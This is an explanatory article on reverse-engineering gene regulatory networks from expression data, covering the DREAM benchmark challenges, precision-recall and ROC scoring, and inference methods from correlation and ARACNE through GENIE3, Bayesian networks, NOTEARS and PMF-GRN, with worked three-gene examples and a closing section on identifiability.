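# Reverse-engineering gene regulatory networks from high-throughput data

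## The problem and how answers are scored

A gene regulatory network describes which genes in a cell control the activity of which others. Biologists can establish a single connection by experiment, but even a bacterium has thousands of genes and more than a million possible connections, and no assay detects them all at once. Since the late 1990s, when it became practical to measure thousands of genes together, researchers have tried to compute the connections from such measurements. They call this reverse engineering or network inference.

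### Genes, messenger RNA and transcription factors

A gene is a stretch of DNA that the enzyme RNA polymerase can copy into messenger RNA (mRNA). Ribosomes then read the mRNA to build a protein.

Cells control which proteins they make and when, and much of this control is over how often each gene is copied into RNA. Proteins called transcription factors bind to specific short DNA sequences and change how readily the polymerase copies a nearby gene. A factor activates a gene if it raises the rate of copying and represses the gene if it lowers the rate. Since transcription factors are products of genes, one factor can regulate the gene for another, forming chains and loops of control. A single factor typically acts on many genes, and several factors may act on the same gene, sometimes in competition.

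Chains of regulation make the word "regulates" ambiguous. If factor A activates the gene for factor B, and B activates gene C, then A affects C without binding near it. *Data- and knowledge-based modeling of gene regulatory networks* (Linde, Schulze and colleagues, 2015) uses "interaction" for both direct and indirect influence. A method that reports an edge from A to C has detected a real influence, but a test of direct regulation counts that edge as an error.

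### What the instruments record

Three technologies have supplied most of the data. In a microarray experiment, researchers extract RNA from a sample of cells, copy it into DNA with a fluorescent label, and wash it over a chip that carries thousands of probes, each matching a known gene. The brighter a probe glows, the more mRNA of that gene the sample contained. A chip can detect only the genes it has probes for, and the signal saturates for very active genes. RNA sequencing uses no probes. A machine reads the copied fragments and software counts how many match each gene, which measures a wider range of activity and can detect uncatalogued genes. Both techniques average over all the cells in the sample. Single-cell RNA sequencing avoids this by attaching a molecular barcode to each cell's RNA before sequencing, but one cell yields very little RNA, so many of the counts are zero. A zero may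 mean that the gene was silent or that the experiment missed its mRNA.

In each case the analyst gets a table of numbers, with samples or cells as rows and genes as columns. DREAM5, the fifth in a series of blind tests of inference methods, included a table for the bacterium *E. coli* that came from 805 microarrays covering 487 experimental conditions.

None of the three technologies measures a transcription factor's activity. The table has a column for the factor's own mRNA, but the cell still has to make protein from that mRNA, and the protein may be inactive until something activates it. For example, the *E. coli* factor CueR becomes active in the presence of copper. Timing is also a problem. *Deep and Probabilistic Models for Gene Regulatory Network Inference* (Skok Gibbs, 2026) describes a sequence in which the factor's mRNA peaks and then declines while the protein accumulates, a signal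 activates the protein, the protein binds DNA, and only then does the target's mRNA rise. An early sample therefore shows plenty of factor mRNA and little target mRNA, while a late sample shows the reverse, and the analyst cannot tell from the table when in the sequence a sample was taken.

Most methods rely on the mRNA levels of a transcription factor and its targets rising and falling together. In *Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference*, which reports the DREAM5 results, Marbach, Costello and colleagues (2012) call this a fundamental assumption of the algorithms. They found that it held in *E. coli* but not in yeast.

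### The task as a ranking

Formally, a gene regulatory network is a directed graph with one node per gene. An edge from *i* to *j* means that the product of gene *i* controls the activity of gene *j*. Each edge can also have a sign, for activation or repression. In DREAM3, the 2008 round of the tests, participants had to predict the direction of each edge but not its sign.

An inference method takes the expression table, usually with a list of the genes thought to encode transcription factors, and assigns a confidence to every possible edge. It then returns the edges ranked from most to least likely. Prill, Marbach and colleagues (2010), in *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models*, chose this format for DREAM3 because neither the team nor the scorer has to fix a cut-off between "present" and "absent". The format also suits laboratory use, since a group with money for fifty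 experiments can test the top fifty edges.

In DREAM5, for example, the *E. coli* data covered 296 possible regulators and 4,297 genes, which makes about 1.27 million candidate edges. Marbach and colleagues built the reference network from the 2,066 interactions with strong experimental evidence in RegulonDB, a curated database of *E. coli* regulation. That is roughly one interaction for every 600 candidates. Looser standards of evidence give a few thousand interactions. Teams could submit at most 100,000 edges, and the scorers treated the remaining candidates as if they followed in random order. They also left out predictions about genes with no interactions in the reference network.

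### Precision, recall and the two areas

Suppose the scorer cuts the list after the first *k* edges and takes those as the predicted network. Let TP(*k*) be the number of them that appear in the reference network and FP(*k*) the number that do not. Let P be the number of edges in the reference network, and N the number of candidate pairs that are not in it. Then:

- precision = TP(*k*) / *k*, the share of predicted edges that are true
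- recall = TP(*k*) / P, the share of true edges that the list has recovered so far (also called the true-positive rate)
- false-positive rate = FP(*k*) / N, the share of false edges that the list has wrongly included so far

Moving the cut from the top of the list to the bottom traces out two curves. One plots precision against recall, and the area under it is the AUPR. The other, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, and the area under it is the AUROC. A perfect list scores 1 on both. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so a random list has an AUROC of 0.5. Its AUPR is roughly the proportion of true edges among the candidates, which is tiny in gene networks.

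AUROC and AUPR can disagree badly. In an invented network with 10,000 candidate edges, 100 are true. Method A ranks all 100 in its top 2,000, scattered evenly among 1,900 false edges. Each true edge then outranks the 8,000 false edges below the top 2,000 and, on average, half of the 1,900 within it. That is 8,950 of the 9,900 false edges, so the AUROC is 0.90. But precision stays near 5% at every cutoff until all the true edges are recovered, so the AUPR is about 0.05. A laboratory that tests the first 100 edges will find that 95 of them are false.

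Method B ranks 80 of the 100 true edges in the first 80 places. It cannot distinguish the other 20 from non-edges, so they are scattered evenly through the rest of the list. Its AUROC is also 0.90 (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5).

| | Method A | Method B | Random list |
|---|---|---|---|
| True edges in the top 100 | 5 | 80 | 1 |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| AUPR | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The ROC curve can mislead because N is so large. In *E. coli*, a false-positive rate of 1% looks excellent on the curve, where it sits near the left edge, but it amounts to some 12,700 false edges, about six times the number of true edges in the reference network. Prill and colleagues therefore reported the areas under both curves, noting that only the precision-recall curve shows whether the first few predictions are right. Skok Gibbs prefers the AUPR for comparing methods. She cautions that some of the "false"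 edges in both measures may be real, because pairs missing from the reference network have usually just not been tested.

The DREAM5 organisers ranked teams across several networks by a single score. They compared each AUROC and AUPR with those of 25,000 random networks to get a *p*-value, the probability of doing that well by chance. They then averaged −log₁₀ *p* over the three networks that had a reference, and averaged the AUROC and AUPR results. The score is fine for ranking, but it measures distance from chance, and with a million candidates a list can be far better than chance and still mostly wrong. In the benchmark table of *KBoost*, a paper on a later inference method, that method has an overall score above 300 on the DREAM5 data, which corresponds to a typical *p*-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰, but its AUPR is 0.43 on the simulated network, 0.04 on *E. coli* and 0.02 on yeast.

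### Why the field wanted a blind test

By the mid-2000s, biologists had little basis for choosing among the many algorithms available. In *Gene Expression Prediction by Soft Integration and the Elastic Net*, one of the winning teams of 2008 attributed this partly to researchers publishing favourable results on their own data sets. Such comparisons could still be careful. In 2006, a group that included James Collins and Timothy Gardner tested four classes of algorithm on 445 *E. coli* microarrays against 3,216 known interactions, and checked some new predictions in the laboratory. They reported that CLR, an algorithm they had developed, improved average precision by 36% over the next-best method. In DREAM5, a blind comparison that Collins helped devise, several teams beat CLR by a wide margin.

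According to IBM Research (2012), Gustavo Stolovitzky's team at IBM was developing network algorithms and wanted a better way to find out how accurate they were. To provide an outside test, Stolovitzky and Andrea Califano of Columbia University organised the Dialogue on Reverse Engineering Assessment and Methods, or DREAM. Its founding workshop met in New York on 7 and 8 September 2006. In the abstracts collected by DIMACS (2006), the mathematics centre that co-sponsored the meeting, they proposed a shared repository of data and methods, and regular conferences at which participants would infer networks "of known but undisclosed" structure. *Dialogue on reverse-engineering assessment and methods* (Stolovitzky, Monroe and Califano, 2007) sets out the arguments of that first meeting. The first challenge ran from July to October 2007.

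DREAM was modeled on CASP, a contest in predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins. CASP uses proteins whose structure a laboratory has just determined by X-ray crystallography but agreed not to publish yet, so contestants can't look up the answer. DREAM also used unpublished data from cooperating laboratories where it could. In DREAM3, forty teams took part, downloading the data in June 2008 and having three months to submit predictions. The scorers did not know which team had made each prediction or how.

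The CASP arrangement does not quite work for real gene networks, because there is no supply of newly solved networks to withhold. The *E. coli* interactions used in DREAM5 were already in RegulonDB, and the microarray data came from a public archive. The organisers therefore replaced the gene names with codes and did not say which organism each data set came from. They did tell teams which genes were putative transcription factors and some details of each experiment, such as which gene had been deleted. Disguising the genes also kept teams from using a lot of knowledge that a biologist would normally use, so the test measured what a method can get from expression data and experimental descriptions.

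Blind scoring also did not protect against badly posed questions. One DREAM3 challenge asked teams to identify four measured signalling proteins in a diagram, but Prill and colleagues admit that the description misrepresented two of the four measurements. The mistake was discovered only after the scoring.

### Should anyone score a network at all?

At the conference that followed the first challenge, some participants raised a more basic objection, arguing that a contest should ask only for predictions of things one can measure. Expression levels can be measured, but a regulatory network is a model built from many experiments, and scoring one model against another when nobody knows the truth may do more harm than good. The founding paper had already acknowledged much of this, describing the existing maps of molecular interactions as "at best, a fragmentary and only partially correct representation".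 Anshul Kundaje and colleagues had proposed an alternative at the 2006 workshop, which was to judge their method, MEDUSA, by how well it predicted gene expression in experiments not used to train it.

Prill and colleagues accepted that the objection had merit, and DREAM3 included two challenges that asked participants to predict withheld measurements. They also kept the network challenges, reasoning that because researchers still published inferred networks and funders still paid for them, somebody should check whether the algorithms worked as claimed.

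The DREAM3 results themselves provide a better argument for keeping them. In one of the measurement challenges, teams had to predict the levels of signalling proteins after various drug treatments. The two best teams filled in the missing values statistically, one of them by looking up the most similar measurements, and neither used a model of the signalling network. Good predictions of measurements are therefore no evidence that anyone has found the wiring, at least when the withheld experiments resemble the ones supplied.

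To deal with the remaining problem, the missing truth, the organisers turned to simulation. If a computer generates the expression data from a network that the organisers specified beforehand, the reference network is complete and correct by construction. Prill and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up some realism to get truth. Pedro Mendes, who built such simulations, had warned at the 2006 workshop that the more realistic he made his artificial networks, the less well they served to define a clear score.

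## How the inference methods work

Two genes can vary together because one regulates the other, because a chain of other genes connects them, or because a third gene regulates both. Inference methods differ mainly in how they try to tell these cases apart. Marbach and colleagues sorted the methods in DREAM5 into regression, mutual information, correlation, Bayesian networks, combinations of these, and other methods, some of which scored knockout experiments directly.

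A three-gene example makes the families easy to compare. Gene A activates gene B and B activates gene C, with no direct link from A to C. Suppose that each gene's expression has mean 0 and variance 1, that the effects are linear with Gaussian noise, and that samples are unlimited:

B = 0.8 A + noise  
C = 0.8 B + noise

A perfect method would report A→B and B→C and nothing else.

### Correlation and partial correlation

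The simplest score for a pair of genes is the absolute value of their Pearson correlation. In the example, A and B correlate at 0.8, B and C at 0.8, and A and C at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The false edge between A and C ranks last of the three, but in a genome-wide list it would rank above the many true edges with correlations below 0.64. A and C would also correlate at 0.64 if B were a shared regulator that activated both at 0.8. Emmert-Streib, Glazko and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Inference and Reverse Engineering of Gene Regulatory Networks*, point out that people build correlation networks to explore what groups of genes do, not to map causes.

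Partial correlation measures how far two genes still vary together once the linear effect of a third has been taken out of both:

r(AC | B) = (r_AC − r_AB r_BC) / √[(1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²)]

Here the numerator is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0, so the A–C edge disappears. With many genes, one can remove the effect of all the other genes on a pair at once. If Ω is the inverse of the covariance matrix, the partial correlation of genes *i* and *j* given every other gene is −ω_ij / √(ω_ii ω_jj). Methods that use this formula are called Gaussian graphical models.

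The sample covariance matrix has no inverse when there are fewer samples than genes, which is the usual situation. One remedy is to remove the effect of only a few genes at a time. The algorithm starts with every pair of genes connected and deletes the pairs whose correlation is zero. It then deletes pairs whose partial correlation is zero given any one other gene, then any two, and so on. One published version stops at three. Another remedy, the graphical lasso, estimates the inverse with a penalty that sets small entries to exactly zero.

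Partial correlation can also create false edges. Suppose two unrelated factors A and D each act on C with strength 0.6. Their correlation is zero, but their partial correlation given C is −0.36 / 0.64 = −0.56, because among samples with the same level of C, a high level of A tends to go with a low level of D. A method that conditions on every other gene will connect A and D. The step-by-step algorithm avoids this error because it deletes the edge between A and D at the start.

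### Mutual information and ARACNE

Correlation can also miss a relation that is not a straight line, for instance when a factor activates a gene at moderate levels and represses it at high ones. Mutual information covers such cases. For two variables X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero only if X and Y are independent. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For Gaussian data the formula reduces to −½ ln(1 − r²), equivalent to the one that Altay and Emmert-Streib (2010), in *Inferring the conservative causal core of gene regulatory networks*, use in their simulations. The cascade therefore has mutual informations of 0.51 for A–B, 0.51 for B–C and 0.26 for A–C.

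The earliest method of this type, relevance networks, keeps every pair above a threshold, so it also keeps A–C. *ARACNE*, by Margolin, Nemenman and colleagues, added a step to remove such edges.

1. Replace each expression value by its rank among the samples, and estimate the mutual information of every pair of genes.
2. Shuffle the values of each gene across samples, which destroys any real association, and recompute the mutual information for 100,000 pairs. Use the result to set a threshold, and drop every real pair below it.
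3. In each set of three genes whose three edges have all survived, mark the edge with the lowest mutual information.
4. Once all triples have been through step 3, delete the marked edges. The order in which the algorithm visits the triples then makes no difference.

A theorem called the data processing inequality justifies step 3. If A and C interact only through B, then I(A; C) cannot exceed either I(A; B) or I(B; C), because information about A cannot increase on the way through B. In the cascade, 0.26 is the lowest of the three values, so ARACNE deletes A–C and gets the network right. Margolin and colleagues prove that ARACNE always recovers the correct network if the true network is a tree (a network without loops), all interactions are between pairs, and the mutual informations are exact.

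The inequality only works in one direction, though. An indirect pair is never stronger than the links that carry it, but the weakest pair in a triple need not be indirect. To see the consequence, let A also act weakly on C:

C = 0.2 A + 0.6 B + noise

Biologists call this arrangement a feed-forward loop. All three edges are now real.

| | Cascade | Feed-forward loop |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of A–B, B–C, A–C | 0.80, 0.80, 0.64 | 0.80, 0.76, 0.68 |
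| Mutual information (nats) | 0.51, 0.51, 0.26 | 0.51, 0.43, 0.31 |
| Partial correlation given the third gene | 0.62, 0.62, 0 | 0.59, 0.49, 0.18 |

A–C is still the weakest pair, so ARACNE deletes a true edge. Margolin and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm will open every three-gene loop. They offer a tolerance setting that spares an edge if it is nearly as strong as the next weakest, but they recommend values below 15%, which would not help here because 0.31 is 28% below 0.43. They defend the choice by saying that ARACNE is meant to recover some interactions with high confidence, not all of them. Altay and Emmert-Streib's own algorithm, C3NET, is stricter and lets each gene contribute only its strongest edge, so it also loses A–C.

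ARACNE has other limitations. If C is active when exactly one of A and B is active, neither factor alone carries any information about C, so ARACNE misses both interactions. Margolin and colleagues think such pure cases are rare in biochemistry. They also chose to work with pairs because about 100 samples are enough to estimate a two-gene distribution, while a three-gene distribution takes roughly ten times as many. A more common problem involves genes whose proteins form one complex, such as the ribosome. The cell keeps the amounts of these proteins in balance, so the genes' expression levels follow each other more closely than they follow any transcription factor, and ARACNE tends to connect the genes to each other. Mutual information is also symmetric, so an edge has no direction unless the analyst supplies a list of transcription factors.

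### Correcting for the background: CLR

In a collection of microarrays from many laboratories, some genes covary weakly with almost every other gene, either because the experiments cover conditions unevenly or because differences between laboratories remain in the data. Any single mutual information threshold will then admit too many edges for these genes or too few for others. Faith, Hayete and colleagues (2007), in *Large-Scale Mapping and Validation of Escherichia coli Transcriptional Regulation*, designed CLR (context likelihood of relatedness) to correct for this.

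For genes *i* and *j*, CLR computes a z-score z_i, the number of standard deviations by which their mutual information I(*i*; *j*) exceeds the mean of all mutual informations involving gene *i*. It computes z_j the same way for gene *j* and scores the edge as √(z_i² + z_j²). Negative z-scores have to count as zero, or squaring would turn an unusually weak association into a strong one. For example, a mutual information of 0.35 is unremarkable (z = 1) for a gene whose values average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, but z is 6 for a gene whose values average 0.05 with the same standard deviation.

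CLR assumes that regulation is sparse, so that nearly all of a gene's mutual information values are background. This is less true of a transcription factor that regulates hundreds of genes. Its true targets raise its estimated background and so lower each other's scores.

CLR also has no step that tests whether B explains the link between A and C. If all three genes have a background mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the A–C edge scores 6.0 in the cascade, where it is false, and 7.4 in the feed-forward loop, where it is true. A cut-off that keeps the true edge, which ARACNE wrongly removes, will usually keep the false one too.

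### Sparse regression and TIGRESS

The methods so far score pairs and then, in some cases, go back to remove the indirect ones. Regression methods consider all candidate regulators of a gene together. For each target gene *g* they fit

x_g = Σ β_tg x_t + noise

where the sum runs over the transcription factors *t*. A factor that adds nothing once the others are in the model should get a coefficient of zero. In the example, the regression of C on A and B has coefficients 0 and 0.8 in the cascade and 0.2 and 0.6 in the loop, which is the right answer both times.

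With 300 candidate factors and a few hundred samples, ordinary least squares gives every factor a non-zero coefficient, and most of these are noise. The Lasso adds a penalty, λ Σ |β_tg|, to half the mean squared error, which shrinks all coefficients and sets many to exactly zero. In the cascade, A's coefficient is zero for any positive λ, but in the loop it becomes non-zero once λ falls below 0.36. Whether the Lasso finds a weak second regulator therefore depends on the analyst's choice of λ.

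It also depends on the sample, because A and B are themselves correlated. With 100 samples, the standard error of A's coefficient in the loop is about 0.11, against a true value of 0.2. A different set of 100 experiments could easily give a different list of regulators. Haury, Mordelet and colleagues (2012), in *TIGRESS*, tackle this instability by resampling. They use least angle regression (LARS), a close relative of the Lasso that adds factors to the model one at a time. For each target gene, TIGRESS does the following:

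1. Split the experiments at random into two halves, and multiply the factors' expression values by random numbers between a chosen α and 1.
2. Run LARS for L steps on each half, which gives two ranked lists of L factors.
3. Repeat many times, and record how often each factor appears among the first *l* entries, for every *l* from 1 to L.
4. Average these frequencies over *l* to get the factor's score.

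Earlier versions of stability selection scored a factor only by how often it was selected within the first L steps. In an example plotted by Haury and colleagues, LARS picked one factor first in 57% of runs and among the first two in 81%. With L = 2, the older score is 0.81 and the TIGRESS score is (0.57 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.69. Averaging gives more weight to factors selected early and makes the score less sensitive to the choice of L.

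The scores for each target gene add up to the same total, (L + 1) / 2. Haury and colleagues present this as an advantage, since it puts all genes on a common scale. But if a gene's true regulator is missing from the list of candidates, the scores of the wrong candidates still add up to that total, and the best of them may rank high.

Even with resampling, regression has difficulty with regulators that depend on each other, as in a feed-forward loop, because it favours factors that contribute independently to a target. Marbach and colleagues observed the resulting trade-off in DREAM5, where regression and Bayesian-network methods did better on cascades, while correlation and mutual-information methods did better on feed-forward loops.

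### Tree ensembles: GENIE3

GENIE3 also treats each gene as a separate prediction problem but does not assume that effects are linear or additive. *Inferring Regulatory Networks from Expression Data Using Tree-Based Methods* (Huynh-Thu, Irrthum and colleagues, 2010) models the expression of gene *j* as an unknown function of the other genes' expression plus noise, and estimates the function with a random forest.

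A forest is a collection of regression trees. To grow a tree for target C, the algorithm randomly resamples the experiments and looks for the split, such as "B above 0.3", that most reduces the variance of C within the two groups. It then splits each group again, and so on. At every split it considers only a random subset of the candidate genes, which makes the trees differ. GENIE3 grows 1,000 trees per target.

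Each split earns the gene it uses a credit:

credit = n Var(S) − n₁ Var(S₁) − n₂ Var(S₂)

Here S is the group of *n* samples before the split, and S₁ and S₂ are the groups after it. A gene's importance for the target is the sum of its credits in a tree, averaged over all trees. This average is the weight of the edge from the gene to the target. For 100 samples from the cascade, a split at the median of B reduces the variance of C from 1 to 0.59 in each half, which gives a credit of 41. A split at the median of A gives a credit of 26.

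The tree therefore splits on B in preference to A, but A's credit does not drop to zero as its coefficient does in the Lasso. After one split on B, the samples in each half still differ in their level of B, and A carries some information about that difference. A also gets credit when the random subset includes A but not B. In the feed-forward loop, the first-split credits are 37 for B and 29 for A, so A's direct effect on C adds only a little to the credit A already gets as a proxy for B.

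Huynh-Thu and colleagues first scale every gene to unit variance. The importance scores for a target's possible regulators add up to roughly the target's total variance, so links to highly variable genes would otherwise fill the top of the ranking. As with the fixed totals in TIGRESS, the drawback is that the possible regulators of a gene the forest cannot predict on new data receive as much total importance as those of a gene it predicts well. When the researchers weighted each gene by how well its forest predicted held-out samples, the networks got worse.

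On *E. coli* data, the random subset size that gave GENIE3 a lower prediction error also gave a worse ranking of the known edges. GENIE3 assumes that the genes that best predict a target's expression are its regulators, and this result is direct evidence that the best predictors can be other genes. In simulated networks, GENIE3 ranked a gene's regulators lower the more regulators the gene had.

GENIE3 gives separate weights to A→B and B→A, whereas mutual information gives one score for the pair. The difference between the two weights is at best weak evidence of direction, because two genes in a linear Gaussian relation predict each other equally well.

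### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network describes the joint distribution of all the genes as a product, with one factor for each gene given its direct regulators, or parents:

P(x₁, …, x_p) = Π P(x_i | parents of x_i)

The cascade A → B → C, for example, has the joint distribution P(A) P(B | A) P(C | B). The missing arrow from A to C means that C does not depend on A once B is known. Regression methods score one target at a time, whereas a Bayesian network method searches for the complete graph that best accounts for the data, after subtracting a penalty for complexity.

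One common score is the Bayesian information criterion, which is the log-likelihood of the data minus ½ ln *n* for every parameter, where *n* is the number of samples. In the feed-forward loop, adding the edge A→C to the graph A→B→C raises the log-likelihood by about 0.017 per sample. With 100 samples, the gain is 1.7 and the penalty for the extra parameter is 2.3, so the search will more often than not leave out the true edge. With 500 samples, the gain is 8.7 and the penalty is 3.1, so the search will almost always find it. The typical error of these methods on small data sets is therefore to miss weak regulators whose effect is mostly masked by a stronger one.

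Searching is hard because the number of possible graphs grows rapidly with the number of genes. Three genes allow 25 graphs without cycles, and ten genes allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. Finding the best-scoring graph is NP-hard, so software uses heuristics. Margolin and colleagues, who used Bayesian networks for comparison, ran a greedy search that repeatedly makes the change that most improves the graph's score. When no change improves the score, the search restarts from a random graph. Faith and colleagues tried publicly available programs on the whole *E. coli* genome. Some ran out of memory, and the others had not produced a network after several weeks.

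They then wrote their own program, which allowed each gene at most two regulators. It scored all the one- and two-regulator models of each gene and weighted each edge based on the scores of the models that contained it, rather than picking one best network. At first the program also required the network among the transcription factors to be free of cycles. Removing that requirement made it faster and more precise, and they note that this also made it a form of linear regression rather than a Bayesian network.

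The ban on cycles is a handicap in biology, where feedback is widespread. Dynamic Bayesian networks avoid it by giving each gene a separate node at each time point, so that A can affect B at the next time point and B can affect A at the one after, but they need time-series data. With steady-state data, different graphs can also fit equally well. A→B→C, its reverse, and a graph in which B regulates both A and C all get the same score, however many samples there are.

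### Differential equations: the Inferelator

Time series offer a more direct approach, which is to model how fast each gene's mRNA changes. In its simplest form the model is

dx_i/dt = Σ β_ij x_j − α_i x_i

where β_ij is the effect of factor *j* on the production of gene *i*'s mRNA and α_i is the rate at which that mRNA decays. Bonneau, Reiss and colleagues (2006), in *The Inferelator*, introduced the best-known method of this type and used it to predict gene expression in the salt-loving microbe *Halobacterium* under new perturbations.

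Replacing the derivative with the change between successive samples, divided by the time between them, turns fitting the equation into an ordinary linear regression for the unknown β's. The method in *DREAM4* first shortlists regulators for each gene with a faster score, such as correlation or CLR, and then estimates the coefficients by LARS with a Lasso-type constraint. Madar, Greenfield and colleagues (2010) explain in *DREAM3* why the two kinds of method are combined. Mutual information scales well to many genes and has few parameters to estimate, while a dynamical model takes more computation but may give the direction of an edge and predict how expression changes over time.

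The example shows how timing can help distinguish the cascade from the loop. Suppose B and C both have a decay rate of 1, so that time is measured in mean mRNA lifetimes, and A switches from 0 to 1 at time zero. C starts to rise at once in the loop, but in the cascade it cannot respond until B has built up. After a tenth of a lifetime, C has reached 0.003 in the cascade and 0.021 in the loop, a sevenfold difference. Once the levels settle, the values are 0.64 and 0.68.

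To use this, the experimenter has to sample early and measure precisely enough to detect a change of 0.02. If the samples are far apart, the difference quotient is a poor estimate of the derivative and the advantage is lost. The equation also uses the factor's mRNA in place of the active protein, so when the protein takes time to accumulate, even a direct effect appears late and can look indirect.

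At steady state the derivative is zero and the equation becomes x_i = Σ (β_ij / α_i) x_j, which is the regression model again. Steady-state data therefore determine only the ratio of each effect to the decay rate. *Inference of Genetic Networks from Pseudo Time Series* (February 2026) shows that GENIE3 also corresponds to the steady state of a differential equation, one in which the production term can be any function of the other genes.

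### Scores from knockouts

All these methods can run on observational data, although most compilations include some knockouts. If an experimenter has deleted factor *i* and measured all the other genes, a much simpler score is available:

z_ij = (x_j with *i* deleted − typical x_j) / standard deviation of x_j

Each deletion is often measured only once or twice, so the typical value and the standard deviation have to come from the other experiments. This assumes that most deletions do not affect gene *j*. Marbach and colleagues list several variants among the DREAM5 entries. One team used a model of the measurement noise to judge whether a target had changed, and another gave extra weight to perturbation experiments in an analysis of variance. A third combined knockout z-scores with the Inferelator and a version of CLR that allows for time lags.

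A knockout shows the direction of regulation. Suppose that deleting a gene in the example lowers that gene's expression by two units. In the cascade, deleting B then lowers C by 1.6 and leaves A unchanged, while deleting C changes neither A nor B. Correlations between the three genes could not show this direction. A knockout can still miss an edge, for instance if a second factor compensates for the deleted one.

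Knockout scores do not separate direct from indirect effects, however. Deleting A lowers C by 1.28 in the cascade and by 1.36 in the loop, so A→C ranks high whether or not the edge exists. Removing every edge that a longer path might explain would also remove a true edge in the loop, as ARACNE does. Deleting B and then A as well distinguishes the two cases more cleanly, because the second deletion has no further effect on C in the cascade but lowers it by another 0.4 in the loop. But testing all pairs of the 296 possible regulators in the *E. coli* data would take 43,660 double knockouts.

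### Later methods

Much of the newer work keeps one of these designs and changes a component. GRNBoost2 is GENIE3 with gradient boosting in place of the random forest, so each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. According to Skok Gibbs, both are popular for single-cell data because they can handle large, sparse tables and need no information about time or experimental conditions. The original GENIE3 is also still used. *From binding to networks*, an April 2026 review of plant biology, gives an example in which GENIE3 predicted 79 targets of a wheat transcription factor that controls leaf ageing, based on 850 public RNA-sequencing samples.

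Other methods use an inferred order of cells in place of measured time. A single-cell experiment destroys the cells it measures, so researchers cannot follow one cell over time. Software can instead arrange the cells along an inferred path of development, where each cell's position is its pseudotime. SCODE, for example, fits linear differential equations to expression along pseudotime. Any error in the inferred order carries over into the network.

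NOTEARS, which Xun Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2018, gives a new way to search for a causal graph without cycles. Instead of moving from graph to graph, it adjusts a matrix W of edge strengths by continuous optimisation. It minimises the squared error of predicting each gene from its parents, plus a Lasso penalty, subject to the condition

h(W) = trace(e^(W∘W)) − p = 0

where W∘W contains the squares of the edge strengths and *p* is the number of genes. The exponential is a sum of powers of W∘W, and the diagonal of the *k*-th power adds up all the routes that lead from a gene back to itself in *k* steps. If there are no cycles, all these terms vanish and h is zero. For the feed-forward loop h is 0, and adding an arrow of strength 0.5 from C back to A raises it to about 0.04. Because h changes smoothly with the edge strengths, standard optimisation software can push it towards zero.

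The squared error makes NOTEARS sensitive to units. For two genes with correlation r, the total error is Var(A) + (1 − r²) Var(B) under A→B and Var(B) + (1 − r²) Var(A) under B→A. Ignoring the penalty, the error is therefore lower when the arrow points to the gene with the larger variance. Multiplying one gene's values by ten can reverse the arrow, and scaling both genes to unit variance produces a tie. The method gets directions right when noise accumulates down the network and the data keep their original scale, but neither condition is guaranteed for normalised expression data.

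Deep generative models combine a matrix of this kind with neural networks. If z is the part of each gene's expression that the other genes do not account for, the linear model is x = xW + z, and so x = z(I − W)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. W holds the direct effects and (I − W)⁻¹ holds the total effects. In the cascade, the entry for A→C is 0 in W and 0.64 in (I − W)⁻¹. DeepSEM, from 2021, builds both equations into an autoencoder, a network that compresses each cell's expression and then reconstructs it, and adds neural-network layers to capture non-linear effects. After training, the researcher reads the edges from W. This approach relies on there being only one W that reconstructs the data well, which a good reconstruction does not guarantee.

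Skok Gibbs's own model, PMF-GRN, estimates the activity of transcription factors, which the expression table does not record and the other families of methods mostly ignore. It treats the table as the product of two unknown matrices, one for the activity of each factor in each cell and one for the effect of each factor on each gene, and returns an uncertainty for every edge. Because many pairs of matrices have the same product, PMF-GRN narrows the choice by starting from prior evidence about which factor can regulate which gene, such as the presence of the factor's binding sequence in accessible DNA near the gene. Current versions of the Inferelator use similar evidence in their regressions, including the version that Skok Gibbs, Jackson and colleagues adapted to single-cell data in *High-performance single-cell gene regulatory network inference at scale* (2022).

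Supervised methods learn from known edges. STGRNs and GRNFormer, for instance, train transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, on pairs of genes labeled by whether the first regulates the second. This removes the need for an explicit assumption about what regulation looks like in expression data, but it requires enough reliable labels, which Skok Gibbs notes remain scarce outside a few well-studied organisms and experimental settings.

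## What expression data can and cannot determine in principle

Some errors of these methods shrink as samples accumulate, but others would remain even with unlimited, noise-free data, because several different networks would fit equally well. A network is identifiable if, under stated assumptions, it is the only one compatible with the data.

### Graphs that fit equally well

The cascade A→B→C, its reverse, and the graph in which B regulates both A and C can all produce correlations of 0.8 between A and B, 0.8 between B and C, and 0.64 between A and C, so they get the same Bayesian network score. In the reverse cascade, B = 0.8 C + noise and A = 0.8 B + noise. When B regulates both genes, A = 0.8 B + noise and C = 0.8 B + noise. For Gaussian data, the means, variances and correlations describe the distribution completely, so no statistic can separate the three graphs.

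The tie does not depend on these numbers. P(A) P(B | A) and P(B) P(A | B) are two ways to write the joint probability of A and B, and therefore

P(A) P(B | A) P(C | B) = P(B) P(A | B) P(C | B) = P(C) P(B | C) P(A | B)

Any distribution that one of the graphs can produce, the other two can produce as well.

The remaining orientation, A→B←C, is different because it makes A and C independent. In general, two acyclic graphs are equivalent if they connect the same pairs of genes and agree on every place where two unconnected genes regulate a third. By this rule, the 25 acyclic graphs on three genes fall into 11 classes. The feed-forward loop connects every pair, so it has no such place, and all six orderings of its genes are equivalent. For example, B = 0.76 C + noise and A = 0.67 B + 0.17 C + noise reverse every arrow in the loop but give the same correlations of 0.80, 0.76 and 0.68. Well-designed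 software leaves an edge undirected when the data don't determine its direction. The three algorithms that *Causal network models of SARS-CoV-2 expression and aging* compares on lung cells all return graphs with both directed and undirected edges.

An experiment on B distinguishes between networks that fit the data equally well. If the experimenter holds B two units above its mean, regardless of its usual regulators, only genes downstream of B can respond.

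| True graph | Change in A | Change in C |
|---|---|---|
| A→B→C | 0 | 1.6 |
| A←B←C | 1.6 | 0 |
| A←B→C | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The choice of gene matters because holding A fixed instead of B would change nothing else in the second or third graph, so those two would still be indistinguishable.

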